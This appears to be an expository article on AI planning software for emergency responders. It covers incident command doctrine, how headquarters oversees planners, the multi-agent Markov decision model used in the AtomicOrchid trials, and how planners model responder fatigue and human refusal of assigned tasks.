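# AI Planning Agents for Emergency Responders: Oversight, Trust and the Division of Decisions Between Headquarters and the Field

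## How emergency responders are commanded, and where planning software fits

A planning agent, or planner, is a program that works out which emergency responders should do which tasks, and in what order, then issues or recommends that plan. It serves a headquarters (HQ), the command post or control room where officers follow the whole incident and direct the crews. Field responders, such as firefighters, medics and soldiers, carry out the tasks at the scene. Researchers have worked on planners since around 2000, at first in simulated disasters and later with volunteers running across real ground. Falconer (2026) reported in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* that AI already helps American agencies detect and monitor wildfires, while software that decides where to send crews is still at the research stage.

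A computer can compare far more combinations of crews and tasks than a commander can. The harder question is who should hold decision authority, the right to make a decision final, whoever proposed it. Emergency services already have rules about who gives orders to whom, and planning software has to fit into those rules or replace them.

### One commander and a short chain below

American emergency services use the incident command system (ICS), a standard hierarchy that lets people from different agencies work as one organization. Local, state and federal agencies began developing it in the 1970s to fight fires in California, and it is now part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which the federal government created under a 2003 presidential directive. The doctrine is still in force, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026)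 cites the statute and directives that require the department to use it.

One Incident Commander runs the incident. Where several agencies have legal responsibility, their representatives form a Unified Command and agree on common objectives. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) describes how objectives become tasks. The head of the responsible agency sets the overall objectives, and the commander develops them into detailed objectives and strategies. An operations chief then chooses tactics, deciding how and where to use each resource. These choices go into an Incident Action Plan that covers a fixed period. In ICS terms, a planning agent does the work of Operations rather than Planning, which mostly collects and distributes information about the situation.

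Two rules shape the chain below the commander. The first is unity of command, under which each person reports to only one supervisor. According to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, this removes the confusion that conflicting instructions cause. The second concerns span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven and recommends five, though incidents often require departing from this guideline. When a supervisor has too many subordinates, FEMA advises redistributing them or adding supervisors in between. If each supervisor has five subordinates, 125 responders need 25 supervisors, who report to five higher-level supervisors, who report to the commander. An order from the commander therefore passes through two people before it reaches a firefighter, and a firefighter's report of a blocked road passes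 through the same two people on its way up.

A planner that sends instructions directly to every responder's phone removes those layers and their delay. It can also break unity of command, because a responder may receive conflicting instructions from the planner and a supervisor.

### Setting the aim and leaving the means

Commanders cannot rewrite the plan every time the wind shifts, so FEMA teaches leaders to state their intent, which covers the task, its purpose and the end state, or how the situation should look when crews have succeeded. In one of its examples, a fire burns on one side of a creek, and a large lumber production area that the local economy depends on lies on the other. The leader tells everyone that the operation must protect that area, so a crew can deal with a spot fire across the creek without waiting for new orders. FEMA also advises supervisors to specify what needs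 to be done and leave the method open.

The US Army sets out a fuller version, called mission command, in ADP 6-0, its command doctrine of July 2019. The idea goes back to Prussian reformers who, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under mission command, the commander's intent states the purpose and the desired end state in a paragraph at most. Mission orders then name the result and leave the method to the subordinate. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then depart from it to achieve the intent. The Army calls this disciplined initiative and requires it. Before acting, subordinates consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If time allows,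 they call the commander first. The commander can delegate authority but remains responsible.

A planner's typical output fits this approach poorly. An instruction such as "soldier A and transporter B, take the fuel at point 22 to safe zone 6" specifies the people, the object and the destination, but not the purpose. If water covers the path to point 22, nothing in the message helps the pair choose a substitute. However, army doctrine allows tighter control where several units must act in step, as in the landing phase of an air assault, and looser control in a pursuit. Bringing two people from opposite ends of a site to the same casualty at the same moment is more like the landing, and central computation is most useful for this kind of coordination.

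Doctrine is weak evidence. The Army illustrates initiative with the paratroopers whom high winds scattered across Sicily in 1943, and who formed small improvised groups and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. A success story in a training text cannot show how often initiative fails.

### What headquarters and crews each know

Officers at HQ try to maintain a common operating picture, a continuously updated overview that everyone on the incident shares, but in practice the sharing is uneven. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, built this imbalance into AtomicOrchid, a game played outdoors on a university campus in which volunteers with phones rescued targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud. HQ had a map of the entire cloud, while players in the field had only the radiation level where they stood, so a team that ignored HQ could walk into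 the most radioactive area.

Crews, by contrast, can see the smoke and fallen trees around them, and they know how tired they are. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, gave Falconer the example of residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and need help to evacuate. A model might have no record of them because, as Fallon said, "It only knows what we can provide to it."

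Exhaustion is especially hard to put into data. FEMA tells supervisors to watch their people for tremors, a racing heart, irritability, confusion and withdrawal, but warns that the signs may be subtle, so someone has to be close enough to notice them. FEMA's examples of news that must reach the commander immediately include a serious injury to a responder and a substantial escalation of the incident, but not a tired crew. Unless someone arranges otherwise, HQ may first learn about a crew's condition when one of its members is hurt.

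### What a planner takes in and sends out

Much of the AI now used in emergency work only provides information, unlike planning software, whose mistakes can send a person to the wrong place. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that transcribes fire-service radio for Watch Duty, a nonprofit alert app. In one July fire, the tool flagged the first dispatch in under 30 seconds. On poor audio it gets about 22 percent of words wrong, down from 38 percent. Volunteers verify each incident and decide whether to send an alert, so they have a chance to catch a mistake before it reaches the public.

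The AtomicOrchid planner takes as input the locations of targets and safe zones, a forecast of the cloud, and the position, role and health score of every player. Each target needs a pair of players with the right skills; fuel, for instance, needs a soldier and a transporter. The planner outputs a set of assignments, each a request for two named players to move one target to one safe zone. It searches for assignments that rescue the most targets with the least walking. It replans, computing a new set of assignments, whenever a team completes a task or a player refuses one.

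The program is built on a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP), a model of several actors who take joint actions with uncertain outcomes. Solving it means finding the plan with the highest expected value. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues explain in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* that an exact solution can't be computed in real time because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of actors. Eight responders with ten options each have 100 million joint choices at a single step. The program therefore computes a good approximation.

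Other planning software works on a scale of days. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assigns elite American fire crews of roughly 18 to 25 people across several wildfires at once. The program uses the state and expected growth of each fire, the location of each crew, travel times and compulsory rest to produce a schedule for every crew. In computational experiments on data from past fires, its plans reduced the area burned by up to twice as much as simple rules such as sending crews to the largest or nearest fire, with both reductions measured against doing nothing. No real crews followed the schedules in these experiments, and the comparison assumes that every crew goes where the program sends it.

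### Four places for the final decision

After planning software computes an assignment, the final decision can rest with the software, the crew, or headquarters, which can exercise it in two ways.

The planning software has full control when it sends instructions and everyone simply carries them out. This happens mostly in simulations, where the responders are also programs.

In an arrangement called "in the loop", a human at HQ must approve each instruction before it goes out. In the later version of AtomicOrchid, HQ staff received the plan first and could edit it before releasing it to the players. Ladris (2026), an American software company, announced in July that its Prime system works on the same principle. Prime calculates a sequence of evacuation orders, an Incident Commander reviews and issues each one, and the system does not contact field units directly. This is the company's own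 account, published while it was still adjusting the models with a small group of government partners.

HQ supervises when the software sends instructions itself while a human watches and can intervene, which is known as being on the loop. How much control this gives HQ depends on how it can intervene. In the earlier version of AtomicOrchid, HQ could display each assignment on a map but could oppose one only by sending the players a text message. Fischer and colleagues describe the human in this position as a supervisor "rather than a deciding authority".

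The crew has authority when its members may treat the instruction as advice. AtomicOrchid players had buttons to accept or reject an instruction. Their authority was narrow, however, because a rejection freed the player only from that one task, and the program then reallocated the others. The law on whether a real firefighter or soldier may refuse an order varies by service.

These labels oversimplify human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) objects to treating "human in the loop" as a safeguard that is either present or absent, because a person who approves a plan, one who monitors a stream of actions and one who inspects the result all see different information and face different delays. A single system can also give humans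 different roles in different decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a command-post scenario in which software agents sort incoming reports and allocate vehicles, while humans control high-stakes decisions. Nobody has tried this design at an incident.

Having HQ approve every plan takes up the commander's attention, which makes it less cautious than it looks. Suppose ten pairs of responders each finish a task every ten minutes, and each finished task leads to a new plan. HQ then receives a plan every minute on average, and each plan may move several pairs. The commander must either hold up the responders to read each plan properly or approve plans without properly checking them.

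### One instruction, from computation to execution

The instruction that sends a soldier and a transporter to the fuel at point 22 starts as a snapshot of positions, health scores and the hazard forecast. That snapshot can already be wrong if a phone has reported an old position or nobody has reported a locked gate. The program then optimizes over a simplified model of the site. The best plan in the model can be a poor one at the real site because the model leaves out details such as how much two partners dislike being separated.

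If HQ must approve, an officer reviews the assignment while the cloud keeps moving. The officer may catch the locked gate, having just heard about it on the radio, or may see only a line on a map joining two people to a target, with no sign that the health score used to make the assignment is ten minutes old.

The pair then has to receive the message and understand it. Before adding a planner to AtomicOrchid, Fischer and colleagues ran two sessions in which human coordinators did all the directing by text, and these exposed the weak points of this stage. Messages went out of date quickly, and players who read old ones could be led into danger. Players had trouble saying which target they meant and wasted time on landmarks and compass directions. They usually did not answer HQ, probably because they were moving fast over rough ground while watching their radiation readings. The coordinators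 had to infer from the movement of icons on the map whether players were following instructions, which took attention away from planning. The researchers responded by adding timestamps, numbered targets and the accept and reject buttons. Two sessions on one campus cannot show how common such failures are among trained crews with radios, though none of the causes is specific to students.

Next, the soldier and the transporter may each accept the task, refuse it, or put the phone away without replying and do something else. To HQ, a responder who doesn't reply may look the same as one who hasn't read the message. Since the task needs both people, one refusal cancels it and leaves the other without a partner. The program then has to reconsider the whole allocation, so a refusal at point 22 can change the orders of a team on the far side of the site. If both accept, they still have to find each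 other, reach the fuel and carry it out before the cloud arrives.

Plan reliability is the probability that a plan, once issued, is carried out and achieves what the planner predicted. Small chances of failure at each step compound. If the snapshot, the computation and the approval are each sound 95 percent of the time, and each of two partners has a 95 percent chance of receiving the message, of understanding it and of accepting it, then nine steps must succeed before the work begins. If the steps are independent, the chance that all nine succeed is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 percent. These figures are invented, but the compounding explains why a planner that performs well in simulation can disappoint in the field.

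### From simulated cities to language models

Hiroaki Kitano and colleagues were the first to propose disaster response as a major application for multi-agent systems, and much of the early work used RoboCup Rescue, a simulated disaster in which software agents play the responders. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that such tests assume everyone understands each message and follows it perfectly. In the mid-2000s, DEFACTO put a human commander in charge of simulated fire crews, while the Coordinators program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, developed software to help military units revise their schedules when plans slipped. In the 2010s, the British ORCHID project tested planning software outdoors in a game called AtomicOrchid. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016) report in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* that field players did not always comply when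 the software sent its own instructions, since it had no data on how tired they were or whom they wanted to work with. The team then rebuilt the interface to let people refine the plans.

Some newer planners use language models, which let them work from written descriptions instead of a hand-built mathematical model. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025) surveys work that includes prompting such models to write response plans. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) presents a planner that divides work among robots, replans when a robot or a person reports a change, and can give a task to a human when no robot can do it.

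## How a planner models responders who tire or get hurt

A planner can allow for a firefighter's exhaustion only if exhaustion changes some number in its model. The AtomicOrchid planner is a useful example because Ramchurn and colleagues published its whole model, a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP). The model includes people who weaken, but it handles radiation much better than tiredness.

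### States, actions and rewards

The model divides the disaster area into a grid and time into steps. The state at each step consists of the radiation level in every cell, on a scale from 0 to 100; the health score, position and current task of each responder; and the position and status of each target. A responder can stay put, move to one of the eight neighbouring cells, or carry out a task in her current cell. A joint action is a set of these choices, one for each responder.

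Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the present state and the joint action. They account for uncertainty in the wind that moves the cloud, and for the chance that a responder may not reach a cell because she is tired, injured or has taken a heavy dose. A team can complete a task only if people with all the required roles are at the target. The reward function adds to the team's score when it delivers a target to a safe zone and subtracts from it when a responder's health reaches zero. It also subtracts for every action, to represent the effort of running or carrying.

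A policy assigns a joint action to every state. The Bellman equation gives the policy's value, meaning the total reward it can expect from a state $s$ onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward when policy $\pi$ acts in state $s$, and $P$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The best plan is the policy with the highest value from the starting state.

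A small example with invented numbers shows how a planner can account for tiredness. A pair stands beside a casualty at the edge of a safe zone. Each attempt to carry the casualty in subtracts 1 point, success earns 10, and failure leaves the pair where it was. If a fresh pair succeeds with probability 0.8, the value satisfies $V = -1 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2V$, so $V$ is 8.75. If a tired pair succeeds with probability 0.5, $V$ is 8. Fatigue lowers the value only by making success less likely, and the drop is small because the example has no separate penalty for delay. With a cloud approaching, each failed attempt would also harm health.

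A responder at a point with radiation level $l$ loses $0.02 \times l$ health points per second. At level 50 that is one point per second, so someone who starts with 100 points lasts 100 seconds. At level 10 the same person lasts 500 seconds. Losses add up along a route, so a responder loses less health on a detour through level 10 than on a direct path through level 50 if the detour takes less than five times as long.

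### Too large to solve exactly

With 8 responders and 17 tasks on a grid of 50 by 55 cells, the model has more than 2 × 10<sup>400</sup> possible states. The responders' positions alone allow 2,750<sup>8</sup> combinations, or about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Many standard methods work offline, computing the right action for every state in advance, which no computer could do here.

The AtomicOrchid planner instead works online. It looks for a good action only for the incident's current state, and considers only states that can follow from it. In one step a responder can reach at most nine cells, her own and its neighbours, so eight responders have up to 9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 million, joint positions after a step. Online planning also lets the program use new information, such as a change of wind, when it plans again.

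The program cannot search every sequence of moves, so it first assigns tasks to the whole group and then plans a separate path for each person. This split is possible because responders have to cooperate when they form teams, but once they have their tasks, each can walk to hers without regard to anyone else's route. It greatly reduces computation, but because the routes are planned separately, one partner may arrive early and have to wait, possibly as the cloud approaches.

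### Putting a number on a team

Before it can choose teams, the program needs a value for every possible team at every task. The field trials had 16 targets and two players in each of four roles. Any of four pairs could take a given target, so the program needed 64 values. Each value has to reflect the team's future work as well as the reward for the target, because a rescue that leaves two people close to death also prevents whatever they might have done afterwards.

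The program estimates each value by running a simulation many times. Each run starts from the current state with the team assigned to the task and ends when the team finishes, which yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. If nobody in the team can do any more work, the run's value is $r$. Otherwise it is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is an estimate of the new state's value and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. The team's value is the average over all runs. Responders who pass through the cloud lose health in the simulation too, so a rescue that uses up most of a medic's health will tend to have a lower value than one that does her little harm.

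The planner estimates $V(s')$ with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible future decisions. Each node of the tree is a state of the incident, and each branch is an assignment of tasks to all the free responders. The search favours teams that did well in earlier samples but adds a bonus for teams it has rarely tried, so a few unlucky runs don't rule out a good team.

Ramchurn and colleagues tested what this lookahead contributes in a simulated problem with 17 tasks and 8 responders. With the full program, the responders completed 71 percent of the tasks and all survived. With a version that coordinated the teams but ignored future tasks, they completed 65 percent and only a quarter survived. When each responder took the nearest feasible task, the group completed 41 percent and everyone died. Compared with coordination alone, lookahead added one completed task and saved six of the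 eight responders. A plan that ignores future tasks gives little weight to keeping responders healthy for them, which probably explains the deaths. These results come from one simulated problem, and its responders had only the weaknesses that the researchers wrote into the model.

The list of possible teams stays short because each target needs exactly one pair. If teams could be any size, 30 people could form more than a billion of them. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Scalable Coalition Formation*, Wu and Ramchurn (2020) present a search method for problems of this kind. It can stop at any time with a usable answer, and it finds the best one if it runs long enough.

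### Choosing the teams, then the routes

Once every team has a value, the program chooses the combination with the highest total:

$$\max \sum_{j,k} x_{jk}\, v(C_{jk})$$

The variable $x_{jk}$ is 1 if task $j$ goes to team $C_{jk}$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $v(C_{jk})$ is the team's estimated value. Each task can go to at most one team, and each responder can belong to at most one team. Off-the-shelf software solves this kind of problem, an integer program, efficiently, but the answer is exact only for the estimated values it is given.

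The program then plans each responder's route with a smaller decision process. Its state includes only the cloud and that responder's condition, and its reward function weighs a penalty for walking against the penalty for a high dose. The program solves it with real-time dynamic programming, which simulates repeated trips to the target and corrects its estimates for the places along the way. The search starts from the shortest paths on the map, calculated in advance without accounting for the cloud, so that it doesn't get stuck behind buildings and ponds.

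### One tired firefighter, four changed jobs

One person's fatigue, like a refusal, can change the orders given to people who are well. *AtomicOrchid*, a short paper by Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues for a live demonstration, sets out the rules of the game. A victim needs a medic and a firefighter, an animal needs a medic and a transporter, fuel needs a soldier and a firefighter, and any other resource needs a soldier and a transporter. Under these rules, the order for the fuel at point 22 would go to a soldier and a firefighter, not a soldier and a transporter.

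Suppose one person in each role is available and one target of each kind is waiting. No target needs a medic with a soldier or a firefighter with a transporter, so there are only two ways to keep everyone busy. The planner can send the fresh medic and firefighter to the victim, for an invented value of 9, and the soldier and transporter to the other resource, for a value of 4. Or it can send the medic and transporter to the animal, for a value of 6, and the soldier and firefighter to the fuel, for a value of 5.

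| Assignment | Firefighter fresh | Firefighter tired | Firefighter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim and other resource | 9 + 4 = 13 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Animal and fuel | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

While the firefighter is fresh, the first assignment scores higher, by 13 to 11. When she tires, the value of the victim team in the first assignment falls from 9 to 5, and the value of the fuel team in the second falls from 5 to 4. The second assignment now scores higher, by 10 to 9. All four people get a new partner and a new target, although three of them are as fit as before. The medic also moves from the human victim to the animal. A commander might well object, but the program has added up the rewards correctly, so the fault would lie in the rewards someone chose for victims and animals.

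The switch happens because fatigue lowers the firefighter's value more at one task than at the other. If it had lowered both values by 3, the totals would be 10 and 8, and nobody would have moved. So besides a general measure of how tired somebody is, a planner needs figures for how much that tiredness affects carrying a casualty compared with moving fuel, and few incident commanders could provide them.

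Small errors in the estimates can also change which assignment the program chooses. Suppose single simulation runs scatter around each team's true value with a standard deviation of 5, and the program makes 100 independent runs per team. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.5. The gap between the two assignments depends on four estimates, so its standard error is 1, the same size as the tired firefighter's margin of 10 to 9. About one time in six, noise in the simulation would lead the program to choose the worse assignment, and four people might change places as a result.

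### What the health score leaves out

Ramchurn and colleagues introduce the health score by observing that responders may get tired, be injured or receive radiation, but the rule they give covers only radiation. They have no separate variable for fatigue and instead model it through the transition probabilities, as a chance that a responder fails to reach the place the program sent her to.

A Markov model requires the current state to contain everything that affects what happens next, but the state in this model doesn't record fatigue. Suppose two medics are in the same cell, each with a health score of 90 and no task. One has just arrived, and the other has spent 25 minutes carrying casualties. Their states are identical, so the program must give both the same chance of completing the next carry. The penalty for each action lowers the plan's total score but doesn't change the medic's state,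 so a tenth carry is as likely to succeed as the first.

Injury fits the model a little better, because when a responder becomes incapable, through fatigue or a high radiation dose, the program takes her off the list and plans for the rest. Ramchurn and colleagues write that the program can detect this from the state, but the state contains only health, position and task, and only radiation lowers health. An exhausted firefighter with a health score of 95 would stay on the list unless somebody reported her condition.

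Removing a tired responder is also a crude solution. In the four-person example, removing the tired firefighter cuts the best total from 10 to 6 and leaves the soldier without a partner. The firefighter might have needed only lighter work or ten minutes of rest, but the health rule has no term for recovery. The planner can still give a full task to a responder with very little health left, although her team will score lower in the simulations if its route crosses the cloud.

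The simulations that produce the team values also assume that nobody refuses a task. They therefore overrate any team whose members are likely to refuse, and tired people have good reason to. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues deal with refusals directly in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*.

### What headquarters can observe

For their planner, Ramchurn and colleagues also assume that HQ observes the complete state at every step, through radiation sensors and the responders' GPS positions. They do so partly because a model with incomplete information is much harder to solve, and existing methods could handle only very small cases.

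The assumption did not fully hold even in the game. The sensors reported once a minute, and a statistical filter turned their readings into a forecast of the cloud, with a margin of error. In gusty wind, the forecast became unreliable far from the sensors. The health scores did not have this problem because the game calculated them from each player's exposure, but a planner has no such source for a real firefighter's condition. At least once, the program ruled out a target because it underestimated how fast the players could run, and they rescued the target on a human coordinator's advice.

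Real incidents leave larger gaps in the data. *FireOPS* (2026), which presents a command platform for fire services, analyses the dispatch log of an actual flood. The log did not record whether individual responders had acknowledged a call. Of 375 vehicle entries, 113 had no arrival time. All 375 had a departure time, but in 373 it was identical to the dispatch time, which suggests that the system had copied it. Half of the vehicles with usable times arrived within 9 minutes, while the slowest tenth took more than 51. A planner that relied on this log would treat every crew as already on the road, and it could not distinguish a crew stuck behind floodwater from one that had arrived but not reported it. The platform now records individual acknowledgements, but its developers have not yet measured how often responders give them.

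In *Coordinating Human-UAV Teams in Disaster Response* (2016), Wu, Ramchurn and Chen dropped the assumption that the program has a complete view of the situation. In their partially observable model, the program works with probabilities over the possible states, and drones gather the missing information. This model is also too hard to solve exactly, so they again used an approximation that plans online.

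Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, where each member of a simulated team works only from its own observations and from messages that may arrive late or not at all. The program stores the age of every report and marks missing ones as unknown. A robot can use some of its limited communication capacity to ask whether a human operator is free. In tests with up to 16 robots, 6 humans and 112 tasks, the method beat the best alternative in the largest scenario. The humans in these tests supervise robots from a station, so the results do not cover people who are carrying casualties.

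### Planners that track fatigue

Yuan and colleagues also include fatigue as a separate variable in the state. It changes with work and rest, and their simulated operators can choose to rest. Fatigue can't be measured precisely, so an earlier program by the same group, described in *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the readings contain errors. It corrects for them using how long the person has worked and her cognitive ability, which are easier to observe. This would distinguish between the two medics with identical health scores.

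The 2024 program also penalizes reassigning people, and it decides whether to change the allocation before it works out a new one. In the four-person example, moving everyone gains only one point, so any penalty above one point would keep the original teams. *A priority-driven constructive heuristic for assigning and scheduling spontaneous volunteers* (2026) applies a stricter rule to members of the public who turn up to help after a disaster. Its program never reassigns a volunteer who already has a task, and it limits each person's total working time. Both rules came from interviews with practitioners and earlier research on coordinating volunteers.

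A planner that limits working time doesn't need to measure anyone's fatigue. Boussioux and colleagues set such a limit for wildfire crews, at about 14 days. Their program records only whether a crew has rested during the current schedule, and when an unrested crew reaches the limit, the program removes every option except rest. Until then, it treats a crew near the end of its stint as just as effective as a fresh one. The model can include a penalty for fatigue, but the researchers set it to zero in their tests. This rule is easy to check and needs no sensors, but it treats a crew that spent two weeks on steep ground in the heat the same as one that spent them on standby.

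*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes factory planners that move tasks to a robot when a worker's fatigue passes a safe limit and return them once the worker has recovered. This avoids removing a tired worker permanently, as long as a robot is available to take over.

*Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human–UGV Casualty Evacuation* (Dalland, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed physical model. It plans routes for two people and an unmanned ground vehicle working together to bring out a 100-kilogram casualty. The people can cross dense forest and shallow water, while the vehicle is faster on roads and open ground. An established equation uses the people's body weight, load, speed, slope and terrain to predict how much energy they use. A second model treats their energy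 reserves as connected tanks that drain with exertion and partly refill on easier ground, and their walking speed falls as fatigue increases. The program then looks for the three best places to transfer the casualty between the people and the vehicle.

In simulation, the best handover points cut average mission time by 5.3 percent and the rescuers' energy use by 17.8 percent compared with carrying the casualty by hand. Handing over at the point nearest the casualty that the vehicle could reach cut energy use by 22.4 percent, but the mission took 2 percent longer. Somebody therefore has to decide how much extra effort the rescuers should make to save the casualty a minute. The maps were artificial and covered one square kilometre, and Dalland and colleagues acknowledge that missions this short leave little time for fatigue to matter. The program also finds each route with the basic energy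 equation and calculates the slowing from fatigue afterwards, so fatigue can move a handover point but doesn't directly change the path between two of them.

The accuracy of a separate fatigue variable depends on the figures used to calculate it. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), a study of construction workers and robots, reports that planners commonly use exponential formulas for fatigue, and it criticises earlier planning work for not measuring how people's condition changes between work and rest. The figures chosen can determine the plan. Suppose that fatigue after $t$ minutes of work is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ and that the planner orders a rest when it reaches 0.6. A firefighter would then work for about 46 minutes before resting if $\lambda$ is 0.02, but only 23 minutes if it is 0.04.

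## How a planner allows for responders who refuse or only partly comply

The simplest response to a refusal is to plan again, as the AtomicOrchid program did. Wu and colleagues explain that this works badly because recalculating is slow and everyone must then accept the new plan. If eight responders each accept a plan with probability 0.9 and decide independently, all eight accept only 43 percent of the time, so HQ needs an average of 2.3 plans to get one that everyone accepts. If each accepts with probability 0.8, HQ needs about six.

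The new plan may also repeat the mistake. For example, if a medic refuses to leave the firefighter she has worked with all morning, the new plan may split the pair another way.

### Refusal as part of the model

Wu and colleagues treat refusal as a possible outcome when the program proposes a plan. They extend the AtomicOrchid planner's multi-agent Markov decision process with a probability for each group of responders who might refuse. For a joint action $a$ in state $s$, $\Delta_N(s,a)$ is the probability that everyone in group $N$ refuses and everyone else accepts. The probability that nobody refuses is $\Delta_\emptyset(s,a)$, and the probabilities for all possible groups add up to 1.

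The model assigns a probability to each group of responders that might refuse, because partners may refuse together. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a medic and a firefighter both accept a plan, a 15 percent chance that only the medic refuses, a 5 percent chance that only the firefighter refuses, and a 10 percent chance that both refuse. Overall, the medic refuses 25 percent of the time and the firefighter 15 percent. Treating their decisions as independent would put the chance of a joint refusal below 4 percent instead of at 10. Eight responders form 256 possible groups, but most of the probabilities are zero because people refuse only when they have a reason.

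The state now also includes a list $j$ of how many times each responder has refused at the current step. Each refusal costs the team a fixed amount $C$, and nobody can refuse more than $k$ times. The value of proposing $a$ is then

$$Q((s,j),a) = R((s,j),a) + \Delta_\emptyset(s,a)\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s',0) + \sum_{N \neq \emptyset} \Delta_N(s,a)\,V(s,\,j+1_N)$$

$R$ now includes the penalty for refusals, and $T$ is the transition probability. The middle term covers acceptance, after which the incident moves to its next state and the counts return to zero. The last term covers refusal, after which the incident stays as it was, the count for each person in $N$ rises by one, and the program proposes something else.

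Counting each responder's refusals greatly increases the number of states in the problem. With eight responders and a limit of three refusals, Wu and colleagues put the increase at 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561 times. This leaves out the possibility that a responder has not refused at all. Each count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, combinations.

The limit ends the exchange only because the model assumes that once all the responders have used up their refusals, they will carry out whatever plan comes next. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that people in earlier trials did not refuse indefinitely. That is reasonable for a player who would rather keep her partner, but a firefighter who has refused three times to enter a building because the floor is giving way has the same reason to refuse a fourth time. The model also freezes the incident while people refuse,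 so the modelled harm from a delay does not depend on how fast the cloud is moving.

### Two passes through the search tree

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search performs poorly with this many refusal states because it can simulate only a limited number of futures. In many of them, responders repeatedly refuse the proposed tasks and hardly anyone completes one.

Wu and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans the work in one pass and allows for refusals in a second. In the first pass, the program plans as if nobody ever refuses. It builds a search tree with a value for each joint action, then multiplies each value by the probability that everyone accepts. In the second pass, it goes through the tree from the end back to the present. At each state, it searches for the best plan to offer next, given who might refuse. These small searches can stop as soon as everyone accepts, because the first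 pass has already estimated what follows. The program then corrects the values higher up the tree. This produces a first choice and a set of fallback plans, so the program doesn't have to start again when a responder refuses.

An invented example shows how the first choice can change. Plan A is worth 10 if the team carries it out, but the team accepts it only 50 percent of the time. Plan B is worth 8, and the team accepts it 91 percent of the time. A refusal leaves the team with an outcome worth 2. The expected values are

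$$A: 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6.0 \qquad B: 0.91 \times 8 + 0.09 \times 2 = 7.46$$

A planner that assumes responders will always obey chooses plan A and does worse than if it had chosen B. Responders would have to accept A about 68 percent of the time for it to match B. The better choice also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the planner had a fallback worth 7 ready, A would yield 8.5 and B 7.91, so it would make sense to try A first.

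Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated incident with 8 responders and 17 tasks, running each method 1,000 times. They gave the responders random preferences and set $k$ to 3 and $C$ to 1. The two-pass planner beat replanning by at least 28.3 points (16.6 percent of the 170-point maximum), which is roughly the reward for three tasks. Its lead over plain tree search, which used the same refusal model, grew to 52.4 points (30.8 percent of the maximum) when both could simulate 200 futures per decision. Plain tree search needed 10,000 simulations to reach a similar score. Replanning was also the slowest method.

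These gains are probably the best case, because the planner appears to have used the same preferences that determined the simulated refusals. A real HQ has to estimate them. For two later pilot runs with volunteers, Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities from earlier trials and updated them whenever a player accepted or refused.

### Advice and what people do anyway

This model counts only explicit refusals, so it misses a responder who accepts a task and then does something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cover such cases by modelling only what people end up doing. They start with a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which describes what people would do without advice. The software recommends another policy, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$. The adherence level $\theta$, this literature's term for compliance, is the probability that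 people follow the advice at any given decision. The policy they actually follow is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

The software should therefore choose the advice that produces the best mixture, which may differ from the advice that would be best if everyone followed it. Finding this advice is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process, because the program can average the transition probabilities and rewards of each advised action and the habitual one, with weights $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and then use the standard methods.

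Allowing for partial compliance matters most when one order is safe only if people obey a later one. Suppose a crew can search a building in a hazard zone or stay outside. Staying outside is worth 4. Going in is worth 10 if the crew leaves when HQ orders it out, and minus 20 if it doesn't. With full compliance, HQ should send the crew in. If the crew obeys the order to leave with probability $p$, going in has an expected value of $10p - 20(1-p)$, or $30p - 20$, which exceeds 4 only when $p$ is above 0.8.

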